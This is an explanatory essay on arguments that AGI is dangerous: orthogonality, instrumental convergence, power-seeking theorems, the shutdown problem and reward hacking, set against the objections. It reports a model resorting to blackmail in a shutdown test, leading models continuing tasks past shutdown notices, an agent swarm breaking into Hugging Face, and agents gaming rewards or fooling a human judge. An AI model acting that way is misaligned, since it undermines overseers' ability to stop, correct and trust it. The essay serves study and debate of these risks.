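# Is artificial general intelligence dangerous? The arguments, the objections, and whether language models change the answer

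## What the dispute is about and how the systems are trained

An artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches people at nearly all intellectual tasks, and a superintelligence is one that is far better than people at nearly all of them. For decades philosophers and computer scientists have argued about whether building such systems could lead to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's control over its future. Until recently few people outside a small research community paid much attention. By the autumn of 2026 the heads of the largest AI companies, a Nobel laureate in physics and the president of the United States had all taken a side.

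People often overlook the second half of that definition. AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, asks them about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reproduces this wording. A future in which everybody lives comfortably but machines permanently make every important decision would count. Aaron Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that expects disaster from any superintelligence built with today's methods. He left out disempowerment when he told the broadcaster TVW in November 2026 that the median researcher sees something like a 10% chance that the technology "kills us all".

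It is harder to say when a system counts as AGI. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews asked 103 researchers who publish on AI, and 22.3% answered that AGI already exists while 3.9% thought nobody could ever build it, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Small changes in wording can also change the answers a lot. The AI Impacts respondents gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but gave the same odds for automating every occupation only by 2098. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the researchers who ran the survey say it is unclear why the gap is so large. The case for danger does not depend much on how AGI is defined. It requires a system good enough at planning, hacking or persuasion to get past the people in charge of it, even if it does other things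 badly.

Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals its developers or users did not intend. Much of it is trivial, as when a chatbot flatters someone who asked for criticism. It becomes loss of control when people can no longer correct or stop the system. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher now on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems, rather than humans, decide what happens on Earth, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Le « parrain » de l'intelligence artificielle met en garde* (2026).

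Misuse is a separate problem, in which the system does what a person asks and the harm comes from that person's aims. For example, Gulf News' *Inside the fierce debate over whether AI could truly spell humanity's end* reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, blocked a request for help with a proposal to make the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus progressively more harmful. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, lists misuse and loss of control as distinct risks, and his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) ties them to different remedies. Preventing misuse depends on the safeguards that developers put around a model, while keeping control depends on how carefully they train it, how well they can see what happens inside it, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. The dispute over AGI is mostly about control,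 so it depends on how the systems are trained.

### Two training objectives

In reinforcement learning (RL), a system tries actions, and a training program adjusts it towards those that earn more reward. At each step the system is in some state and takes an action, and its environment returns a new state and a numerical reward. Researchers call the system's rule for choosing actions its policy.

Take a cleaning robot in a corridor. One step to its left lies a crumb worth 1 point. Four steps to its right there is a spill worth 5 points, and the exercise ends when the robot reaches either. The state is the robot's position, and the possible actions are a step left and a step right. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected value of

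r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is the reward for the first step, r₁ the reward for the second, and so on. The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, going left is worth 1 and going right is worth 0.9³ × 5, or about 3.6, so a well-trained robot heads for the spill. With γ = 0.5 the spill is worth only about 0.6, and the robot takes the crumb.

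The designers choose the reward but don't tell the robot how to clean. Training finds whatever behaviour scores well, including behaviour the designers never thought of. If the robot earned points for the amount of dirt it collected, the best policy might be to empty its dustbag onto the floor and collect the same dirt again.

A language model begins with a different objective. Developers feed it text that people have written, cut into short pieces called tokens, and at each point the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Its penalty for a single prediction is the log-loss, −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that really did come next. Suppose the text reads "Water boils at a hundred" and the next word is "degrees". A model that gave "degrees" a probability of 0.8 incurs a loss of 0.22 (using natural logarithms). One that gave it 0.1 incurs 2.30.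 Over a whole text the loss is

L = −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where xₜ is the token at position t and the bar means "given the tokens before it". Training changes the model's internal numbers, step by step over an enormous quantity of text, so as to bring L down.

Unlike the robot's actions, the model's predictions have no influence on what comes next, because the text already exists, and the model is not rewarded for steering events. Much of the later argument depends on this difference. A model achieves the lowest average loss when its probabilities match the actual habits of the people who wrote the text. Next-token prediction therefore comes close to producing an imitation learner, a system trained only to do what a person would have done in the same situation.

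### How a current model combines them

In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token, and in doing so it gains most of its knowledge of language and the world. The resulting model can predict text but is a poor assistant. It may well follow a question with more questions, since lists of questions are common in human text. Post-training is everything developers do afterwards to turn the model into an assistant or an agent.

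Post-training includes learning from human preferences, a method that La Nouvelle Tribune credits to Christiano. People read two answers to the same request and pick the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a second network, the reward model, to give every answer a score s. The scores are fitted so that the probability of people preferring answer A to answer B equals 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B)). Scores of 2 for A and 1 for B, for example, correspond to a predicted chance of about 73% that people would choose A. The developers then run reinforcement learning on the language model with this score as the reward, usually adding a penalty for moving far from the pretrained model. The terms used for the robot also apply here, where the state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the reward arrives when the answer is complete.

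Another part of the training uses no human judges. Developers choose tasks whose answers a program can check, such as math problems with known answers or code that has to pass a set of tests. The model writes out a long chain of reasoning and gets a score of, say, 1 if its final answer passes the check and 0 if it doesn't. In the simplest version, only the final answer is scored, so training reinforces any approach that produces a passing answer, whether or not a person would have used it.

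AI Frontiers' *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* (2025) compares this last kind of training to that of AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that mastered board games with strategies people sometimes find incomprehensible. The essay argues that the first language models got their broadly human-like goals from imitation, and that those goals may drift as developers add more training towards checkable results. This is a conjecture, and the essay does not measure any drift. It does show why it is out of date to describe a 2026 model as either "just a text predictor" or a pure reward maximiser.

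The general argument that AGI is dangerous claims that high intelligence can go with almost any goal (the orthogonality thesis) and that almost any goal gives a system a reason to seek power (instrumental convergence). Most of the disagreement about AGI is over whether this argument holds, whether it rests on evidence or only on reasoning about imagined machines, and whether it applies to a system trained first on human text.

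### From game players to long-running agents

The AI systems under dispute have changed over time. In the 2010s the most striking learning systems were reinforcement learning agents that played Atari games, Go and chess. It was natural to picture a dangerous AI as a much stronger version of one, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) encouraged readers to do so. Many people ignored the worry or took it for science fiction, and Müller and Bostrom (2016) gave this as their reason for surveying experts in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. Their median respondent gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by about 2040 to 2050. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, the typical system was a fluent and mostly polite chatbot, but alarm still rose. Looking back in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei criticized some of the most prominent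 alarmed commentators of 2023 and 2024 for using quasi-religious language and demanding extreme measures without enough evidence. For most of the following two years the pessimists seemed to be losing the argument, according to a Bloomberg analysis that Insider.gr published in Greek in September 2026. By then companies were running language models as agents, which plan and use tools to carry out long tasks. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) lists programming, mathematics, research and coherent work over extended periods among their abilities, and thinks these make it plausible that AI systems could soon design their own successors. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test, which gave the pessimists a real incident to cite.

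### Who stood where in autumn 2026

Many people warned about AI in September, many of them from inside the companies building it. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused the two firms of racing to build systems they could not fully control. Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, whose job at Anthropic is to align its models with human values, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10%. International Business Times Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reported that Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate, told the BBC that 10% seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", but also that nobody knows how to estimate the chance.

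In his September essay, Amodei called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. His two reasons, according to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace*, were that AI was becoming able to speed up its own development beyond what people could understand and control, and that the Hugging Face agents had shown severe misalignment. Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company could coordinate the pace of its work with other laboratories, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had already called for a global watchdog led by the United States, according to an opinion column in the Financial Express.

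Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, took the opposite view and said "there is a 0% chance" of an AI doomsday (Hong 2026, *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*). He was referring to the end of the world by 2030, whereas Hubinger and Hinton were talking about a decade. Huang also accepts that AI carries risks, but he thinks companies can engineer safety into their products and that existing law on product liability and cybersecurity already applies, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *What did Jensen Huang say about AI ending the world by 2030?*. President Trump went further and called the fear of rogue AI a hoax. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argued in August that people overstate the dangers and should worry more about a single company or government controlling the technology. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, likewise named "capture and centralized control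 of AI" as the biggest danger, in remarks that TVW quoted.

Other sceptics objected to the quality of the evidence. Mediafax's *De la accidente nucleare la pierderea locurilor de muncă*, a summary of a WIRED panel, reports comments by Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who once worked on safety at OpenAI. She complained that people discuss extinction without quantifiable evidence while concrete hazards, such as putting AI models into nuclear operations, need rigorous assessment. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, an essay by two long-standing critics of environmental alarm, found little sign that the Hugging Face agents acted of their own volition, though it granted that software can do terrible damage without being autonomous. Khlaaf's complaint seems stronger, because misalignment concerns what a system does, and an agent can cause harm by pursuing an unintended goal without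 having anything we would call volition.

Each camp also questioned the other's motives. Nvidia's revenue depends on companies continuing to build AI, and some venture capitalists suspect that the market leaders want a slowdown to protect their lead. These suspicions may be fair, but they have no bearing on whether the argument is sound.

Researchers who weren't speaking for a company were also divided. In the latest AI Impacts survey, conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026, the median respondent gave a 10% chance of human extinction or comparable disempowerment, up from 5% a year earlier. Only about one in ten of the people invited replied, and AI Impacts thinks the survey probably underrepresents staff at the leading companies, so the figure is a rough guide to opinion in the field. In the smaller Cybernews survey, nearly four in ten respondents wanted development of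 the most advanced systems to slow down. But most respondents saw the main risks in how people would use AI and in its effects on society, and almost half expected its long-run effect on humanity to be good.

The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of AI leading to extinction or permanent loss of control before 2050. Omni reported the results in *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*. Three mathematics professors at Chalmers University in Gothenburg put the risk between 60% and 80%. Others called it low and the evidence very weak, and still others said far too little is known to estimate it.

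## The paperclip maximiser and the argument from power-seeking

The standard illustration of the general argument is the paperclip maximiser, which Nick Bostrom introduced in 2003. Suppose a company builds a superintelligence and gives it a single final goal, to make as many paperclips as possible. At first the system runs the factory well. But it could make more paperclips with more steel, electricity and computers, and it will make none if somebody switches it off or changes its goal. People are therefore an obstacle, and they also occupy land and use materials that could go towards paperclips. A system able to get past them would do so, even without hating them, and would turn the Earth, and as much of space as it could reach, into paperclips and paperclip factories. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) describes the maximiser as a stock example of an agent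 with an arbitrary and potentially dangerous final goal. The same argument applies to any other goal that leaves out human welfare.

Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, made a similar point about a harmless-sounding robot that plays chess. Unless its designers are very careful, he warned in *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009), the robot will resist being turned off, because it can't win games while it is off. It also needs computing power and would benefit from money for chess books and tutors, so *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) predicts that it will develop subgoals of acquiring more of these things. It may even make copies of itself and spread them out so that losing one matters less. Omohundro also expected almost all such systems to protect their goals from modification. If someone reprogrammed the robot to play draughts, it would win less chess, and it judges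 that change by its current goal of winning at chess. Nobody has to program these tendencies into the robot, because they follow from its goal and competent planning.

### Four premises

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the argument its two general theses, orthogonality and instrumental convergence. With two more premises, about what the systems could do and what would follow, it runs like this:

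1. Orthogonality: almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a very capable system need not have goals that people would approve of.
2. Instrumental convergence: survival, resources and other forms of power help with a wide range of final goals, so capable agents will tend to seek them whatever their final goals are.
3. Capability: developers will build systems able to gain power even when people try to stop them.
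4. Disempowerment: a system that succeeds will leave humanity permanently without control over its future, which is an existential catastrophe.

Other writers divide the argument differently, and Joe Carlsmith's version has six premises, but most of the philosophical dispute is about orthogonality and convergence.

A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it pursues because it helps with a final one. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean, roughly, skill at finding means to ends. Many people object to orthogonality on the grounds that a mind clever enough to take over the world would surely realise that paperclips are not worth pursuing. *Bostrom on Superintelligence* (2014), a commentary on his book of that year, says he replies that a final goal could be overwhelming and stay stable over time. It also stresses that he claims only that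 somebody *could* program a system that way.

Orthogonality is thus a claim about what is possible. It implies that intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals, but it gives no reason to expect that the systems people build will have bad ones. Tarsney adds a separate premise for this, that alignment is difficult. Developers may find it hard to give a system the goals they want, or at least to be confident, before they use it, that they have succeeded.

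Tarsney lists several reasons why a superhuman system that seeks power might be catastrophic. Losing control to it might be a catastrophe in itself. The system might use its power for a final goal that is terrible for people, as the paperclip maximiser does. Or the best way to gain and keep power might involve killing or enslaving the people who could threaten it.

### How much power?

In his statement of instrumental convergence, Bostrom observes that some things would raise the chances of achieving a wide range of goals, and infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates these two claims and points out that the argument from power-seeking requires a stronger claim, namely that most capable agents would seek so much power that their success would permanently disempower humanity. Showing that power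 is useful, or even that most capable agents would seek some of it, is not enough.

Thorstad, a philosopher, uses himself as an example. Money would help with many of his goals, and he hopes his employer will keep paying him. Yet he would not rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and the welfare of other people. Hardly anybody tries to rule the world. Most people would fail, but Thorstad adds that most also find the prospect unappealing.

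The weak thesis, that power is useful for many goals, is hard to deny. Almost all the disagreement is about the strong thesis, that capable AI would seek power to a catastrophic degree. Thorstad's comparison with people is less reassuring than it first looks, because human values stop him from robbing a bank, and orthogonality implies that nobody can assume a machine would share them. An agent that cares only about paperclips has nothing to weigh against the money. So the question is whether real AI systems would have other values that outweigh the usefulness of power.

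Thorstad thinks writers on the subject move too quickly from "misaligned" to "catastrophically misaligned". A system that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned but almost completely harmless. To be dangerous, a system would have to give far too little weight to human disempowerment, or so much weight to something else that it would accept disempowerment to get it. In a well-known example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a superintelligence told to cure cancer as quickly as possible gives every living person tumours, because this is the fastest way to run medical trials.

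Thorstad replies that this is a plausible failure for a machine that receives its goal as a bare formula, but not for one that understands language. He gave Russell's case to GPT-4o, a model he calls far from the best, and it refused to infect anyone and explained why. He accepts that simpler systems have gone wrong because their rewards were badly chosen, but thinks a model trained on text covering nearly all of human knowledge is much less likely to misread its task so badly.

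This experiment supports less than Thorstad wants it to. A chatbot's description of what it would do is weak evidence about what an agent built on it would do over a long task with real tools. A model can also understand morality without acting on it. A paperclip maximiser could know that people object to dying, and would need to know this to plan around them. Evidence that training on human text gives a model human-like motives, as well as knowledge of them, would count against the strong thesis.

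### A theorem about keeping options open

Until about 2019, the case for instrumental convergence rested mostly on stories. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, had imagined a machine that sets out to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an open problem in mathematics, and turns the planet and everyone on it into computing hardware to do it. Critics such as Yann LeCun replied that people who worry about this are projecting human instincts onto machines. Turner, Smith and colleagues tried to settle the matter with proofs in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019).

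They use the same framework of states, actions, rewards and a discount factor γ as the example of the cleaning robot. But instead of fixing the reward and looking for the best policy, they fix the environment and ask what the best policy would be under many different reward functions. They define the power of a state as the average, over all these reward functions, of how well an agent could do from there:

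POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

R(s) is the reward for being in state s, V*(s) is the discounted total reward that the best policy earns starting from s, and E is the average over reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and cannot change that reward. The factor at the front converts a discounted total into an average reward per step, which keeps the measure finite as γ approaches 1.

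In a simple example, a machine has two actions. "Off" shuts it down for good. "Go" takes it into a hallway, from which it can enter room A, B or C and stay there forever. Each state has a reward picked at random between 0 and 1, independently of the others and with every value equally likely. The reward for being shut down averages 1/2, so shutdown has a power of 1/2. From the hallway, the machine can pick the best of three rooms. The highest of n such rewards averages n/(n + 1), so the hallway has a power of 3/4, and "Go" leads to more power than "Off".

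The best action depends on how patient the machine is. For a very patient machine, with γ close to 1, the brief stop in the hallway barely matters, so the best action is the one that leads to the end state with the highest reward. Each of the four end states (shutdown and the three rooms) is equally likely to have the highest reward, and three of them lie past the hallway, so "go" is best 3 times in 4. The hallway's power is also 3/4, but that is an average payoff rather than a probability, and the two match only because the rewards are uniform. A very impatient machine compares only the rewards for shutdown and the hallway, so "go" is best for it half the time. If there were 99 rooms instead of three, "go" would be best for a patient machine 99 times in 100.

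The result does not depend on random rewards. If a reward function gives 10 to shutdown and 3, 2 and 1 to the rooms, a patient machine should shut down. But those four numbers can be shuffled among the four end states in 24 ways, and in 18 of them the 10 goes to a room. Turner and colleagues prove general theorems of this kind. Roughly, if the options available after one action include a copy of the options available after another, at least half of the shuffled versions of any reward function favour the action with more options.

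Their main application is shutdown, which researchers usually represent as a state the agent can never leave. In Pac-Man, for example, a player caught by a ghost enters a "game over" state, whereas a player who survives can still reach thousands of other outcomes. Staying alive is therefore best for most reward functions, even though most of them have nothing to do with the game's score.

It is not true by definition that the best action usually gains more power. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a small environment in which one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3. The action that gains more power is the best choice only a third of the time, because for most reward functions it is a detour.

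### What the theorem leaves out

Turner and colleagues acknowledge that their results cover only optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can fully observe, and that even superhuman trained systems are rarely optimal. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Prasad Tadepalli showed that the result holds without optimality if the decision procedure is "retargetable", meaning roughly that changing its settings could aim it at other outcomes as easily as at shutdown. They found that many procedures have this property, including some that learn from their environment.

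The bigger omission is that the theorem doesn't model training, the process by which a real system comes to have its goals. It describes a large population of hypothetical reward functions, whereas developers choose one on purpose and check the results, and the resulting system may pursue something other than the reward they chose. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward, though they suspect that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. They also did not prove that agents with more power, in their sense, tend to take power away from others, though they conjectured that patient agents would accumulate resources at others' expense. So the theorem gives good support to the weak thesis and very little to the strong one.

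Thorstad objects to the counting itself with a case he calls Dreamland. Suppose the designers replace the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states in which the machine counts sheep and from which it can never return. If ten sealed dormitories replace "off" in the example above, they make up ten of the thirteen end states, so a patient machine should choose them 10 times in 13. If defenders of the theorem accept this, they must also accept that designers can easily make machines retire by adding dormitories. If they reply that an intelligent agent would treat ten kinds of sheep-counting as much the same thing, they concede that the number of states is a poor guide to what it would do. In that case, the 3 in 4 figure does not show how likely a real machine is to avoid shutdown.

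This objection seems right about the counting. A defender could still answer that we should count only differences that a goal might plausibly be about. Most things anyone would build a machine to do, from curing diseases to winning at chess, require it to be running, and hardly any involve sheep. That is a good reason to believe the weak thesis, but it comes from a judgment about what goals are like, and the mathematics adds little to it.

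Thorstad's other main objection is to the shuffling. Suppose he assigns a value of 1 to helping an old lady across the street and −100 to robbing her. Swapping those values would make him prefer robbery, but it does not follow that he only narrowly avoided having that preference. Adding blackmail and murder to the list greatly increases the number of orderings in which he would commit a crime, without making him any more likely to commit one. Likewise, if developers have trained an AI system reasonably well, the fact that most shuffled versions of its goals would be bad does not show that it nearly ended up with one of them.

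The best reply is that Thorstad's upbringing worked, but whether AI training works as well is an open question. The bad alternatives matter a great deal if training only loosely constrains a system's goals, and hardly at all if the constraint is tight. The theorem can't show how tight it is.

### What follows from not knowing an agent's goals

In 2024, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow went further than Thorstad. As Tarsney reports, Gallow accepts that some instrumental goals are convergent but does not think power-seeking is among them. He warns that the claim becomes trivial if "power" means the ability to achieve one's ends without giving anything up, because power is then useful by definition. Thorstad adds that, on Gallow's analysis, very few goals are convergent under a few restrictions on what one may assume about an agent's desires, and that establishing a worrying kind of power-seeking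 requires more substantial assumptions about the agent.

Tarsney's paper is the most careful attempt to rescue the idea. He drops rewards and discounting. His agent faces a sequence of choices and maximises expected utility, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Each position in the sequence offers a set of lotteries, or ways of spreading probability over the final outcomes, and an agent has more power when it can choose from a wider set. To represent ignorance of the agent's goals, Tarsney draws its values at random, without favouring any outcome in advance.

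If one position offers every lottery that another does and some extra ones, the random agent is more likely than not to choose it. If the position extends the available lotteries in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose it. Tarsney grants that the proofs are elementary, but he thinks the results matter because they also apply when gaining power has drawbacks. When the extra power extends the agent's options in every direction, the agent will accept some small risk of a bad outcome to get it. Survival roughly fits the pattern, since an agent that survives can usually do nothing and get the same result as if it had not survived. Free information fits too, since an agent can always ignore it.

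Tarsney then proves that this has a limit, because no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what random agents choose. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. Position X lets the agent rule out one outcome and leaves the other three equally likely. Position Y lets it raise one outcome's probability to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the rest. An easily pleased agent, which values three of the outcomes at 1 and the fourth at 0, expects 1 from X and 5/6 from Y. A fussy agent, which values one outcome at 1 and the others at 0, expects 1/3 from X and 1/2 from Y. Predicting which position an agent will prefer therefore requires knowing something about its goals. Most real choices are like this, since every option closes off some possibilities.

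Absolute power is an important exception. An agent that had it could bring about any outcome it liked, so no other position could be better for it, whatever its goals. Near-absolute power is almost as attractive, and would tempt most agents unless they were already doing very well without it or seeking it would greatly set back their goals. Tarsney concludes that convergence is more informative about systems with a good chance of near-absolute power than about systems in a crowded world where even the strongest have rivals. This links two of the premises, because a system's capability affects both whether it would succeed in taking power and whether trying would be worthwhile.

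Gallow also argues, in Thorstad's summary, that disempowering people might reduce an agent's options, for instance by leaving it with fewer others to interact with. This is a fair objection to the idea that a machine would exterminate everybody to keep its options open. It has less force against loss of control, because an agent could keep people alive and still interact with them while making sure that they could never interfere. A better objection is that one agent's power need not come at another's expense. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that any one of them could get any topping. Each has absolute power over the pizza without reducing anyone else's. But he expects power to become at least partly competitive once agents want different things and refuse to give way.

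Tarsney acknowledges that he has given no reason to think the goals of real AI systems are anything like random, and that these systems might have values that make them uninterested in power, so he is not defending the whole argument from power-seeking. He and Gallow therefore disagree less than it first appears. Ignorance about an agent's goals supports a modest version of convergence, but an argument for the catastrophic version needs some account of how the agent came to have its goals.

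### Switching the machine off

The obvious response to a paperclip maximiser is to turn it off before it gets far. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, asks whether there is good reason to think shutdown would be difficult when the system's actions would otherwise lead to catastrophe. He first argues that although survival may help an agent with one of its goals, an agent that also cares about human welfare or wishes has strong reasons to stop when carrying on would destroy them.

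Elliott Thornley, another philosopher, proved a theorem about an agent that can press its own shutdown button, leave it alone or prevent anyone from pressing it. Given six assumptions about the agent's preferences, including that it is indifferent to tampering with the button for its own sake, it will reliably prevent the button from being pressed if it expects better results from staying on. Thorstad objects that nobody in this setup has asked the agent to shut down. He gives the example of his dog, which drops what it has picked up when told to, even though it would rather eat it. Also, if people urgently ask a machine to stop, it has probably missed something terrible, so it should lower its estimate of how well things will go if it continues.

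This argument works for an agent that cares about the same disasters as the people making the request. A paperclip maximiser would learn from the request only that someone was about to interrupt production. Thorstad acknowledges that indifference to human preferences would defeat his argument, but he thinks that anyone who expects it must give reasons for expecting it, and that Thornley's theorem does not provide them.

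Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar tried to extend the counting argument to trained agents. They assume that training settles how an agent behaves in situations it has visited but leaves its goals elsewhere completely open, so that every reward function consistent with good behaviour in training is equally likely. In a new situation with one way to shut down and many ways to continue, the chance that the agent will choose shutdown can then be made arbitrarily small. Thorstad replies that current models generalise much as people do. A person who has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes doesn't need a separate lesson about an unattended albino snake. He is right that the assumption of equal likelihood describes current models poorly. But he also accepts a more modest worry, that training may include too few shutdown requests and too few catastrophic risks to teach a model how to respond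 to them.

One of Thorstad's own examples shows how naturally shutdown avoidance emerges. Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained simple agents to collect coins on a small grid, where pressing a button prolongs the game. In Thorstad's illustration, the game lasts two steps unless the agent presses the button, which adds three more. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent often learns to press it, because a longer game lets it collect more coins. Cullen and colleagues' method trains agents to be neutral about how long the game lasts, so they press the button only some of the time and collect fewer coins on average. Thorstad criticises the method because it makes the safer agents less useful. But these agents collect fewer coins only because staying on is useful, as the weak thesis claims.

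### Tests on language models

By 2025 researchers could test language models for shutdown resistance directly. In one experiment that Thorstad describes, Anthropic's Claude 4 read fictional emails revealing that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair, and it responded with blackmail. Thorstad gives more attention to a study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, which he considers the most comprehensive so far. The researchers asked thirteen leading models to solve a list of math problems. Partway through, each model saw a notice that its next request for a problem would trigger a shutdown. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems.

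The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. When the researchers added an instruction to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 67% when they made clear that the shutdown should go ahead even if it interrupted the task. It still resisted 2% of the time when told that shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

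Critics object that the original instructions were ambiguous. Thorstad does not find it surprising that the models carried on, because they had been told to finish a task and had no reason to think the shutdown was more than an interruption. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind clarified the instructions for three leading models by adding that, to comply, they should ask for the next problem as usual, and the resistance disappeared completely. It also disappeared when the researchers told the models that the purpose of the shutdown was to wipe them and replace them with a more capable system. If the models had been trying to preserve themselves, this news should have made them resist more.

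Thorstad adds that this was a single study of a single task, that no serious harm was at stake, and that the problem lay mostly with one model out of thirteen. The last point is true only with the extra instruction. Without it, all three of the most capable models usually kept going, and users who see no need for such an instruction won't write one. Grok 4's 67% is also hard to explain by ambiguity alone, since the researchers had by then told it that shutdown should come before the task. Still, these were 2025 models, and a few sentences of clarification removed most of the behaviour.

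The ambiguity objection weakens the claim that the models have a survival instinct, but the argument from power-seeking doesn't depend on one. Omohundro's chess robot resists shutdown only because it has games to win, and a model that evades shutdown because it has math problems to finish is doing much the same thing. But a true maximiser would keep resisting however clearly people asked it to stop, whereas o3 and GPT-5 almost always stopped when the researchers told them to. For those two models, finishing the task was one aim among others, and a clear instruction could outweigh it.

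## A boat race and a moved coin: reinforcement-learning agents that learned the wrong thing

The philosophical argument explains little about how a machine would come to have a bad goal. From 2016 onwards, researchers training agents to play games showed how this could happen, when some of their agents became very good at things nobody had wanted them to do.

The best-known case comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), which describes an internal test of reinforcement learning on CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most players understand that they should finish the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. But the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. The researchers assumed that a boat with a high score would also be racing well.

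The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each pass to arrive just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but on average it scored 20% higher than human players.

This is called reward hacking, or specification gaming, which means earning high reward in a way the designers did not want. The learning algorithm worked correctly. The designers wanted the agent to finish the race but rewarded a proxy, a measurable stand-in for that goal, and the best way to earn the reward did not involve racing.

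### Why a proxy comes apart from the goal

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind, 2020) reports a collection of around 60 examples. In one, an agent had to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face. It flipped the red block over, which raised that face without any stacking. In another, a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk exploited a simulator bug by hooking its legs together and sliding along the ground. A third agent had to grasp an object while a person judged its attempts through a camera. It learned to fool the person by hovering between the camera and the object.

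The grasping example is the most relevant to current systems because its reward came from human judgments, as does much of the reward in a language model's post-training. With a human judge, nobody has to write a formula for "grasp the object", but the reward then depends on what looks like a grasp to the judge, which is also a proxy for grasping.

Economists call the general problem Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being reliable once people make it a target. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) gives the example of an office-cleaning robot. Ordinarily, a robot that uses more bleach has probably cleaned more. But if its designers reward it for using bleach, it might pour the bleach down the drain.

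A proxy can work well for a weak optimiser and fail completely for a strong one. Suppose almost every plan available to an agent has a score equal to its true value, with scores spread evenly between 0 and 10. One plan in 10,000 exploits a loophole, scoring 100 but achieving nothing. An agent that tries ten random plans and keeps the highest-scoring one has about a 0.1% chance of finding the loophole, and otherwise gets a plan worth about 9 on average. An agent that tries 100,000 plans will almost certainly find the loophole and achieve nothing. Both agents use the same proxy, but the second fails because it searches many more plans.

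Krakovna and colleagues therefore expect that specifying tasks correctly will become more important as algorithms improve. They also point out that people welcome the same kind of inventiveness when the reward is right. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, astonished experts with its 37th move in the second game of its match against the champion Lee Sedol, and the move helped it win. The researchers know of no objective way to distinguish such a move from a flipped Lego block, so somebody has to say what the task was for.

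It is also hard to find a proxy that an agent could never game. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* calls two reward functions unhackable if no change of policy can raise the expected reward under one while lowering it under the other. If the agent can choose its actions with any probabilities, two reward functions are unhackable only if one is constant or, trivially, both rank all policies identically. Roughly, two different rewards are like two different compass directions, in that some step always takes you forward in one and backward in the other. But the theorem doesn't show that the loss would be large or that training would produce it, and useful unhackable pairs do exist if the agent is limited to a finite set of policies.

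### The coin at the end of the level

Designers need to do more than fix faulty rewards, as CoinRun, a simple platform game, shows. The agent starts at the left of each level and must get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a single coin at the far right. Collecting the coin earns the only reward, as OpenAI's *Quantifying generalization in reinforcement learning* explains. A program generates the levels, so the agent can practise on a huge number of them and cannot succeed by memorising a few.

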